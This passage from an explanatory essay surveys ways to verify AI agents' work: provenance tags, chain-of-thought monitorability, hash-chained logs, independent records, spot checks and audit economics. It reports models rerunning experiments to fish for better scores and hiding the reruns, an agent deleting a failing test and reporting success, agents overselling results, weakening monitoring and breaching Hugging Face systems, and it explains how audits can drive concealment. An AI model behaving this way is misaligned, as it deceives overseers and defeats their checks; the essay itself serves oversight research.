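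ScientistOne did best on all the checks, but its developers designed both the system and the audit, so an outside audit would be more convincing. As ScientistOne writes, it tags each number with the log line it came from, and a program then compares the two. Of 639 numbers, 627 (98%) matched to within 5%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker certified 23%, which suggests that recording each number's source during the work is far easier than reconstructing it later. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because that checker had to find the sources afterwards and required closer matches. An overseer can ask for such tags in advance, but a tag shows only where a number came from, not whether it was the right number to report.

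### Picking the best of many runs

A number can be genuine and correctly labelled and still mislead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. Adjusted for how much it slowed down training, Sol's method produced an improvement 15% as large as that of the published technique. Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

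Both models reported better results than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its write-up. Both models also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little and were largely based on earlier work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but that they couldn't rely on any of the results without checking them.

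Repeating runs and reporting only the best one can make an unchanged method appear sizeably better. Suppose the method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true level, and the best of twenty about 1.9 points.

None of the earlier checks would find this. The score is arithmetically possible, it appears in the files with the right label, and rerunning the method with the same random seed reproduces it exactly. If the hospital's agent had run method seven twenty times and reported the best five, the analyst could trace every number in the report to a real run of method seven. To notice the problem, she would need a complete list of the runs, including the fifteen the agent left out.

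## Reasoning traces

An agent that runs method seven twenty times and reports only the best five runs may first have written down that plan in its reasoning trace, so an overseer who reads the trace might learn what the report leaves out. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought (CoT), another name for a trace, treated it as a way to interpret the model. But a trace can be either the reasoning that produced the answer or a justification written for an answer the model had already reached, and the two can look the same.

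### Why some problems need written steps

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does a lot of arithmetic at once, but it can only build on the results of the layers below it. A model with 100 layers that answers immediately has room for roughly 100 steps in sequence, which is too few for a calculation of 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use the text as memory and start from that result at the bottom of the stack when it chooses the next token.

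The repeated squaring in verifiable delay functions is a problem of this kind. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on repeated squaring and two other problems that experts believe to be sequential. The transformers needed only a few layers when they produced a trace, but without one they needed a huge number of layers or failed completely.

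Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the length of a trace affects which problems a transformer can solve. If the trace grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, to about 10 tokens for a question of 1,000 tokens, it adds little. If it grows in proportion to the question's length, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed amount of memory that reads its input one symbol at a time. If it can grow polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the question's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

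Part of this argument depends on a conjecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that nobody has proved that the simple circuits used to model a transformer without a trace can't solve all the problems that a transformer with one can. As with hash puzzles, the computation is necessary only if there is no shortcut. The theorems also describe what a transformer could do with the right weights, which may differ from what it learns to do in training.

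### Long multiplication and a capital city

Suppose someone asks a model for 4,738 × 6,295. A useful trace might look like this:

| Step | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 4,738 × 5 | 23,690 | 23,690 |
| 4,738 × 90 | 426,420 | 450,110 |
| 4,738 × 200 | 947,600 | 1,397,710 |
| 4,738 × 6,000 | 28,428,000 | 29,825,710 |

If the model uses these lines, changing one of them should change the answer. Changing the second row to 436,420 and recalculating the later totals should make the answer 10,000 too high. A trace that reads "I multiplied carefully and checked the result" wouldn't help a model that needs the intermediate numbers.

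Now suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia. It can recall Canberra without writing anything first. It can add a short rationale about the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, but deleting it wouldn't change the answer. It could also write a fluent rationale for Sydney, the country's largest city. The forgery cost F of either rationale is a few dozen tokens.

A multiplication trace can also be easy to fake. Anyone can write wrong partial products that add up to a wrong total, and a reader who doesn't check the arithmetic will accept them. The trace is good evidence that the model did the work only if the answer is right, the model couldn't have produced it without writing out the steps, and the model didn't get it from another source, such as a calculator.

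It is difficult to be sure that a model needs a trace to solve a problem. A transformer can in principle multiply without one, so the general theorems don't settle whether multiplication requires a trace. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each attention head, the part that looks up earlier tokens, can look at only one position at a time. They proved that to compute the middle digit of a product, it needs a trace whose length is at least proportional to the length of the numbers. Middle digits are the hardest because they are especially sensitive to changes in the numbers being multiplied. They also trained small ordinary transformers to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits. These failed to generalize without a trace and succeeded at every length with one.

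Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a two-layer model that multiplies four-digit numbers without a reasoning trace. Ordinary training on questions and answers got less than 1% of the products right. The successful model was first trained with the steps written out, then with some of them removed in each round until none were left, and it got 100% right. The team could estimate the intermediate sums from the model's internal values, so the model was still doing the work without writing it out.

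Whether a problem needs a trace therefore depends on the model as well as the problem. An overseer can test this by asking the model to answer problems of that kind without writing a trace. If it usually gets them right, a trace it does write may be an invented account of how it reached the answer.

### Changing the trace to see what happens

Early experiments found many reasoning traces that misrepresented why the model gave its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". Models then chose A more often on new questions, but their traces gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

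Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether changing a model's reasoning trace changed its answer. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 traces per question, typically about four sentences long. They cut some traces short and inserted mistakes into others.

On algebra word problems, having the full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On easy science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and accuracy was 96% either way. The necessity argument predicts this difference, because the model could already answer the science questions without writing out its reasoning.

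In one algebra problem, the model clearly used its reasoning trace to reach its answer. The problem was about a population in which 30% owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and picked 4.67%.

An answer can also be wrong when it does depend on the trace. Answers to one set of logic questions depended on the trace more than answers to any other set except algebra, but using a trace raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. A faithful trace reflects how the model got its answer, which is little evidence that the answer is true.

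Lanham and colleagues also replaced the traces with rows of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no intermediate results, and accuracy didn't improve. Rewording the traces made little difference, which suggests that the benefit came from their meaning and not from information hidden in the phrasing. Amiri and colleagues later proved a related limit for their simplified transformer. It can tell whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s using a trace as long as the string, but if it writes only dots, the number of dots has to grow faster than any polynomial in the string's length.

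Studies agree less about what happens as models grow. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after writing a trace more often than one with 175 billion did. But *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their steps more. The results probably depend on how researchers measure reliance. A model that answers more questions correctly without a trace has fewer answers left for the trace to correct, so it can look less faithful just because it is better at the task. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines this problem.

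A single trace can also mix steps that helped produce the answer with text that didn't. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different positions to find where they influence the answer most, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) studies text that a model writes after it has settled on an answer. In the multiplication example, a paragraph of reassurance after 29,825,710 would make the trace longer without adding evidence of work.

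### Hints that models don't mention

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its reasoning models mention the hints they use. After a model got a hard multiple-choice question wrong, the researchers gave it the question again with a hint, such as an expert's opinion or a piece of grading code that contained the answer. If the model now answered correctly, they assumed it had used the hint and checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports that 60% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint when it was an expert's opinion, and none did when it was grading code.

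METR got similar results when it repeated the test, but it doubted that they meant as much as people thought. Some of the answers that seemed to come from the hints may have been luck. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same questions without hints, the second run correctly answered 16 of the 52 questions that the first had gotten wrong. The hints were also so simple that a model could read off the answer without needing to write about them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly objects to counting a trace as unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint.

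METR wrote 131 clues, many of which took some work to understand. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Each clue came with a hard math problem that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and the answers were whole numbers, which are difficult to guess. METR counted a clue as needing a reasoning trace if the model solved it no more than 1% of the time when told to answer immediately.

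It collected 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a version of the open model Qwen 3. The model plausibly failed both to show its steps and to mention the clue in only three runs, and even in those it may have solved the original problem.

This strongly supports the necessity argument, but the standard was lenient. A trace passed if it showed the main steps, even if it was wrong about where they came from. METR illustrates this with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This trace would pass because it shows all the arithmetic, even though the dream is made up. It is good evidence of how the model calculated the number but poor evidence of where the calculation came from. Under the stricter standard that a trace must acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliable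 even when the clues were hard.

The setting was also artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt that strongly encouraged the models to use them.

### How much a reader can learn from a trace

A trace can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose trace of a long multiplication leaves out 2 × 2 = 4. Anyone who knows that 2 × 2 is 4 can still follow the trace. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, prefer to measure *monitorability*, which is how well a reader can predict something about a model's behavior from what the reader can see.

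In a similar test, METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the mathematics problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well on clues that needed no trace, even though many of those traces never mentioned them. An answer that appears without a derivation probably looks suspicious to a reader who knows how hard the problem is.

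These rates are less impressive if the behavior is rare. Suppose 100 runs in 10,000 use a clue. The detector would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag about 376 runs that didn't, so only about a fifth of its warnings would be right. The warnings may still be useful for choosing which runs to examine, but a warning alone isn't enough to conclude that a run involved cheating.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a wider set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some compare a model's behavior with and without a change such as a hint. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. Experts list these, and a second model has to identify from the trace which one the first model used. In almost every setting, reading the traces was more informative than reading only the model's actions and answers. Longer traces were generally more informative,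 but traces revealed very little in one test of flattery, where the model could agree with someone without working anything out.

OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform about as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and its trace is easier to monitor. This uses more computing power, but an overseer might reasonably accept that if the smaller model has to do more of its work in text.

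At the hospital, the analyst could read the trace for signs that the agent had rewritten the scoring script. Changing the script so that the tests still pass takes some planning, which the agent would probably do in writing, but it could describe a mediocre result as "promising" without any planning. The trace is also weak evidence that the sixty runs took place, because an agent can easily write "all sixty runs finished" whether or not they did. Reasoning in text can't produce the scores, which come from running code, so the analyst needs the logs as well.

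### When the work leaves the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call readable reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity". The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training is one reason for concern. When a developer rewards a model only for correct answers, training favors traces that help it find them. Rewarding traces for looking good as well encourages the model to write them partly to impress, so a polished trace is no longer much evidence of the work behind it. METR cites research suggesting that such training can remove signs of unwanted behavior from the trace without ending the behavior. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI tries to avoid strong direct pressure on traces for this reason.

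Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. A length limit, for example, rewards a model for writing less. OpenAI followed two large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful overall loss of monitorability, but it warns that much larger runs might turn out differently.

In one of its tests, monitorability did seem to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues later found that the fall was mostly noise. For each question, the test compared 30 answers given with an intervention to 30 given without it. If the intervention has no effect, chance alone will make it look effective on about half the questions. The test then marks the trace down for not revealing an influence that never existed, much as the hint tests counted a lucky guess against the model.

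The team now uses 60% of the answers to select questions where the effect is clear, and the rest to measure monitorability. With this method, too few questions remained after step 600 of training to give a reliable figure. That removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that monitorability stayed the same.

The link also weakens when a company shows customers a summary instead of the original trace. For the multiplication, a summary might read "multiplied by each digit in turn and added the results". This is accurate but would fit any answer, so faking it is as easy as writing a rationale for Canberra. An overseer who wants evidence of work needs the numbers that the summary leaves out.

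Text written for the reader may be less revealing in other ways. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. The models' reasoning traces for these questions helped a monitor more than their answers did, which OpenAI takes to mean that the models weren't forthcoming with the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also describes a gap between the traces and final answers of open-weight models.

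Finally, a model may stop needing to write out its reasoning. Larger models do more computation for each token, so they can do more reasoning internally. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) describes a 12-layer transformer that could multiply two 15-digit numbers without writing any steps. Developers also have a reason to shorten traces, since every token costs money, and the training that Bai and colleagues studied removes the traces completely.

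Amiri and colleagues' proofs suggest a limit to how short traces can get as problems grow, but they apply to the simplified transformer. The researchers leave open whether a more realistic one could learn to solve the same problems with much shorter traces. For now, an overseer who relies on a model needing to write out its reasoning has to retest whether each new model can answer immediately. If a model fails the test, that shows only that it couldn't answer immediately with that prompt.

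## Logs, spot checks and audits

A reasoning trace can reveal what an agent meant to do, but the hospital's analyst needs a log to find out what it did. How hard a log is to forge depends less on how detailed it is than on who can write to it. If the agent keeps the only log of its sixty runs, F is tiny because a short program can invent every line, however long the log is. If the hospital's own server records when each run starts and finishes, the agent can't add a run to the log without starting one or breaking into the server. Two lines from the server are then harder to fake than forty pages from the agent. AI agents able to write to their own records have altered them, as Gans and Holden note in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026).

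### A hash chain, entry by entry

Engineers often protect logs with a *hash chain*, which makes later edits visible. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one that records which actions an agent's software allowed. For the hospital's sixty runs, a chain would work like this:

1. The logging program starts with a fixed value, since no entry comes before the first.
2. It hashes that value together with the first entry's number and contents, such as the time, the method and the score, and stores the hash with the entry.
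3. It hashes the second entry together with the first entry's hash, the third with the second's, and so on. It only ever adds entries at the end, which makes the log *append-only*.
4. A checker later recalculates every hash from the start and reports the first one that doesn't match.

Each hash therefore commits to the whole log up to that point. If someone changes the score in entry 37, the entry no longer matches its hash. The forger can replace the hash, but then entry 38 doesn't match, and so on to the end. Anyone who can write to the whole log can recalculate all 24 hashes from entry 37 to entry 60 in well under a thousandth of a second, so the chain by itself adds almost nothing to F.

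A copy of the latest hash, kept where the forger can't reach it, makes the log hard to forge. If the analyst holds hash 60, a forger has to find a different log that ends in the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The copy protects only the entries made before it, so if the program sends out a hash after every tenth run, someone who tampers with the log during run 40 can still rewrite runs 31 to 39. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies such a log to robots, suggests sending a copy after every privileged action when the stakes are high and once per mission in a low-risk simulator.

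Who holds the copy also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an organization runs both the agent and the log, outsiders still have to trust that organization.

Checking such a log takes little work. Certificate Transparency, for example, keeps public logs of the certificates that browsers use to recognize websites. It arranges the hashes in a tree instead of a chain, so a checker can confirm one entry without reading the others. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a proof about a log of 80 million events is only 3 KB.

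None of this helps with an entry that was false from the start, because the hash protects false entries as well as true ones. A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says its system doesn't aim for completeness. The system protects the events that reach the recorder but can't guarantee that all of them do.

### Records with different writers

To find false and missing entries, an overseer needs a second record that the agent doesn't write. *Hearsay* (2026) describes one for a *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. A harness can write anything in its own log, but it has to call the model to get any work done, so an independent program can record every request and reply. A computer then compares the two records to find what the harness left out of its log. Any entry that appears only in the harness's log was invented or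 rewritten.

Signatures and hash chains can't replace this comparison. They protect the entries that somebody recorded, as Zhao explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), but checking whether any are missing requires a record that the agent doesn't write. In *Hearsay*, just giving readers the independent record didn't help. Most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words, and a record of those words shows only that the agent said them.

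Zhao uses an invented case to show how records written by different systems settle a claim. A firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. On 6 March the agent emails a document to a journalist, and its log has an entry for a user's confirmation in the chat window. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, records the delivery. But the server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. If the server's log is complete, this email refutes the firm's claim.

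Confirming the claim would take much more work, because someone would have to match every email at the gateway with a permission. For another email in the example, the firm lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether that email had permission. Even three perfect logs can't show whether the person who clicked "approve" understood what the agent was about to send.

Zhao notes that rules on logging don't yet go this far. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, but it doesn't specify which records would show whether a particular claim is true.

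The hospital's computing bill already provides a second record of the runs. Sixty runs at $15 each cost $900. If the agent ran method seven twenty times and reported only the best five runs, the bill would be $1,125, and the analyst could ask about the other fifteen. To keep those runs off the bill, the agent would need another account to pay for them.

### When a report contradicts its log

An agent's log is sometimes more accurate than its report, even if the agent could have falsified the log. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. A language model read the full transcript of each session and judged whether the agent had oversold its success, for example by declaring unfinished work done. The team refined the judging instructions by hand on sample sessions.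 A case counted as severe if the behavior was blatant and persistent, the transcript contained evidence of malicious intent, or the agent's actions had serious consequences.

In one session, the user wanted the agent to update a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent couldn't get one to pass, so it deleted the test. It noted this in its reasoning and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". In its summary for the user, it wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a green check mark. Someone who read only the summary would have thought that every test had been kept.

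The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. The combined rate is roughly 1.1%, or about 90 sessions, so the headline figure of around 2% applies only to the public collection. Agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of the public sessions. The two groups differed in their users, tasks and models, so it's hard to say why the overselling rates are so far apart.

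The true rate of overselling could be higher. The team took particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases, and a judge given only the transcript can't detect a false claim that nothing in the transcript contradicts.

Reading logs at this level of detail is expensive. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation, where the evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on having AI do much of the reading, or about $300 per transcript. That figure overstates the cost of the transcripts alone, because the evidence also included 1.2 million file fragments that the agents had left on a message board. The investigators also had to worry about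 whether the AI that did the reading was telling them the truth.

### Spot checks

An overseer who can't check every entry in a log can check a random sample. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, 20 of them false, and the overseer picks 50 entries at random and checks them perfectly. Each pick has a 98% chance of being true, so the chance that all 50 are true is about 0.98^50, or 36%. The overseer finds at least one false entry the other 64% of the time. If only one entry in the log is false, the chance of finding it is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

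| False entries in 1,000 | Chance of finding one with 50 checks | With 150 checks | With 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 56% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 96% | Almost 100% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the log if the share of false entries stays the same. With 2% of entries false, about 150 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, whether the log has ten thousand entries or ten million. Sampling is therefore very efficient against a forger who invents a lot. It's much less useful when a single false entry decides the result, such as the score that puts method seven ahead. The analyst should therefore check every entry her decision depends on and sample the rest.

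If 50 random checks of a log find nothing wrong, the overseer can be 95% confident only that less than about 6% of the log is false.

The worker must not be able to influence the sample. As with the spot checks of model outputs, the overseer should draw it only after the worker has handed over the log. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a further problem. If the overseer mostly checks what the worker's report presents as important, the worker can make a weak point less likely to be checked by playing it down. Giving every item some minimum chance of selection, whatever the report says about it, reduces the incentive to do this.

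### When faking stops paying

A spot check that usually misses can still deter forgery if getting caught is bad enough. Suppose the hospital pays a contractor W for a report. An honest contractor earns W − P. A forger spends F on a report that will pass unless the hospital audits it, and the hospital catches the forger with probability q. Let L be everything the forger then loses, including the payment. The forger earns W − F − qL on average, so honest work pays better when

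W − P > W − F − qL, which simplifies to qL > P − F.

Faking is unprofitable when the chance of getting caught times the penalty exceeds what the forger saves. In the hospital's case, P is $1,000 and a forger can make matching tables and logs for $20, saving $980. The table assumes that an audit, which costs the hospital $1,300, always exposes a forgery. The future profits are made-up figures.

| What a forger loses if caught | Share of reports the hospital must audit | Average audit cost per report |
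|---|---|---|
| The $1,500 payment | 65% | $849 |
| The payment and $8,300 in future profits | 10% | $130 |
| The payment and $18,100 in future profits | 5% | $65 |

If the hospital audits one report in twenty, checking costs close to the $50 a report that it hoped for. Auditing at this rate deters forgery but catches little of it, because 95% of any forged reports will pass.

The hospital could instead audit a small part of every report. The contractor hands over all sixty scores, and the hospital reruns one at random and withholds the $1,500 payment unless the score matches exactly. A contractor who fakes ten of the runs saves $150 but has a one-in-six chance of losing the payment, which is an average loss of $250. The saving and the average loss both grow in proportion to the number of faked runs, so withholding the payment is a large enough penalty however many are faked. The rerun costs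 $15, but the analyst still has to spend $400 of her time reading the code.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) works through a similar choice. An applicant can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, with a penalty of 2 for getting caught. The applicant does better by faking when the chance of getting caught is 5%, and by being honest when it's 40%. By the formula above, the two options are equal at 20%.

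These calculations assume that a forger gets only one try. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) considers a worker who can secretly start again, for instance under another name, until the random sample misses the false entries. With a single try and a 10% chance of detection, cheating has no expected profit if the fine is at least nine times the gain from cheating. With five hidden tries, the overseer catches the cheat only if all five samples find a false entry, a 1 in 100,000 chance, so the fine has to be at least 99,999 times the gain.

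### What a penalty means for an AI system

A company that sells AI work can lose money and customers, so the arithmetic applies to it directly. But an AI agent has no savings to lose, and the copy that did a task may have stopped running long before anyone audits the work. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns against solving this by giving agents something to lose. An agent that values its own money may put its interests ahead of its user's, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down.

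A developer can penalize a model during training by giving it a lower reward whenever an audit catches it cheating. The developer can make the penalty as large as they like, but the training method may cancel out much of it. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers the same question several times, and the training program often rescales the rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 answers get a reward of 1, and the one caught cheating gets −1. After rescaling, the cheating answer's score is about −3.9. If its reward were −1,000 instead, it would be further below the average, but the standard deviation would grow by the same factor, so the score would still be about −3.9.

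*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) identifies this kind of saturation as a problem with heavy penalties. In one of its tests, random audits failed to suppress cheating even though each answer had a 33% chance of being audited and the penalty was −2.5. So L in the formula has to be the penalty's effect on the model's behavior, which may be much smaller than the penalty set in the training program.

It isn't clear that models weigh penalties as the deterrence formula assumes. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), programming agents could pass tests by breaking the specification they were supposed to follow. A warning that someone would review the work deterred only one model. A single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in every model, but the formula has no term for such an instruction. About a third of the cheating agents considered in their reasoning whether they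 would get caught, and over 20% falsely reported that their code complied with the specification.

### How audits can improve concealment

An agent that expects an audit can also hide the evidence. The economists Gans and Holden modeled an agent that chooses whether to break the rules and how much effort to put into hiding it. In their model, more auditing deters some violations but leads agents to hide the rest better, so the share of violators that auditors catch can fall.

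An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Three agents would gain 5, 15 and 40 points by faking a result, and the penalty for being caught is 100 points. An audit always exposes an unconcealed forgery. An agent can conceal the forgery with effort equivalent to 16 points, and an audit then exposes it only one time in five.

| Chance of an audit | Expected cost of faking openly | Expected cost of faking and concealing | Agents that still fake | Share of them caught |
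|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 | Those that gain 15 and 40, openly | 10% |
| 30% | 30 | 22 | The one that gains 40, with concealment | 6% |

Tripling the audits deters one more agent. But it also makes it worthwhile for the last agent to conceal its forgery, so auditors catch it less often. An overseer who saw only the number of forgeries caught would probably overestimate how much cheating the audits had stopped.

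Raising the penalty can still deter the last agent. With a penalty of 500 points and a 30% chance of an audit, concealed faking loses the agent an average of 16 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 500, or 46 points, more than the 40 it gains. A 1% chance of an audit would deter it equally with a penalty of 15,000. This is Gans and Holden's more optimistic result. Since a developer decides what its model's training rewards, it can set penalties large enough to make rare audits work.

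The result requires that some evidence of faking survive the agent's attempts to conceal it. If 16 points of effort could erase the evidence completely, faking would take 16 points whatever the penalty, and the last agent would always fake. The result also requires that the agent can't find out in advance which jobs the overseer will audit. If finding out took 2 points, the agent would fake only the unaudited jobs, and the size of the penalty wouldn't matter. The overseer would have to audit 95% of jobs to deter this.

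*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) similarly concludes that a more credible check on where a result came from creates a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence. Audits can still be useful, but this is a reason to base them on records that the agents can't reach. In Gans and Holden's model, the private cost of concealment also matters. For an AI agent, this cost could be close to zero because the provider pays for the computing the agent uses.

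Audits also work badly when an agent has no honest way to succeed. Suppose the hospital pays the $1,500 only for a method that beats its current one, and none of the twelve does. Even if the hospital audits every report, an honest contractor loses $1,000, while a forger who gets caught loses only $20.

Gans and Holden argue that something like this happened in the Hugging Face incident. Most of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves had never been solved by an OpenAI model. Only a correct answer earned credit, and the worst punishment the agents expected was disqualification, so cheating could never leave them worse off than giving up. One remedy is to give some credit for stopping and reporting failure. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat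 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These tests show that the problem extends beyond one incident, though they don't show that credit for stopping would have helped.

The model assumes that the agent correctly judges its chance of getting caught and picks whatever benefits it most. The effect of a single sentence about the rules suggests that real AI models may do neither.

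### Is checking easier than doing?

So far, we have assumed that an audit exposes a forgery with a known probability. That is realistic only if checking work is easier than doing it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples where it clearly is. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but can be checked quickly, and a team may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, though anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

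John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people expect checking to be easier than generating because they have in mind NP, a class of problems whose solutions are by definition quick to check. As a counterexample, he points out that writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop.

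Critics replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program, because she can ask for one that obviously stops and send back anything she can't follow. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 is harder than multiplying 83 by 97, but an overseer who wants proof that 8,051 is the product of two primes can ask for the primes. Checking that web code is harmless is also difficult, so many websites accept comments only in a simple markup language that can't do much harm.

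Ma proposes something similar for science. Authors would publish each paper with a *blueprint*, a diagram showing which evidence and assumptions support each claim. Readers could then check a small piece without reconstructing the whole argument.

Fraud is a harder case for the critics, because a forger will hand in something that looks obviously fine. To accept a log as honest, the overseer has to believe that none of its entries is false, while the forger may need only one false entry. The critics reply that a reviewer, perhaps another AI system, can look for the false entry, and that once the reviewer identifies it as entry 412, the overseer can easily confirm this. That works if the overseer can check entry 412 against a separate record, such as a line on the computing bill. But if the reviewer finds nothing, the overseer learns little unless the reviewer would probably have found a false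 entry if there were one.

Wentworth's defenders add that people would rarely notice good forgeries, so the scarcity of known examples is weak evidence that such forgeries are rare. I find the critics more convincing about evidence that the overseer can specify in advance, such as code, random seeds and the primes. For open-ended work, where the overseer has to accept whatever form the argument takes, Wentworth's warning seems right.

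### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that checks on AI safety research done by AI agents may fail even when the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Much of this research has no clear test of success. Training a model on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. Some of the remaining mistakes may be unlike any that a person would make. For example, an agent might design a test of whether a model schemes against its developers and save it as "scheming_test.py". The model could then read the file name and realize it's being tested, and a reviewer might never think to look at the name.

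This undermines the arithmetic of spot checks, which holds only if the reviewer recognizes every false entry she checks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are false. If she recognizes all the false entries she sees, 50 random checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one. If she recognizes each with only a 5% chance, that falls to about 5%, and reading all 1,000 entries raises it only to 64%.

Errors can also be correlated, since copies of one model share weights and training. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe. If each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 10%. A reviewer who shares the assumption wouldn't find the error by spot-checking any one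 paper.

A second AI system may not help if it resembles the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) presents a thought experiment in which an agent checks purchase orders and invoices, and a supplier hides an instruction in a note to make the agent overlook a problem. An auditor built on the same family of models would probably fall for the same trick, while one built on another company's model would fail almost independently. If the trick fools each model 10% of the time, it would fool both of two independent models only 1% of the time. However, models from different companies may share more weaknesses than the thought experiment assumes, since they learn from much of the same text.

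Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch, and they don't measure how many errors reviewers miss. To find out, they suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team looks for them. If the second team found 45 of 50 planted errors, an overseer could estimate that the team misses about a tenth of similar errors. The test wouldn't measure how often the team misses kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

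## Debate between AI systems

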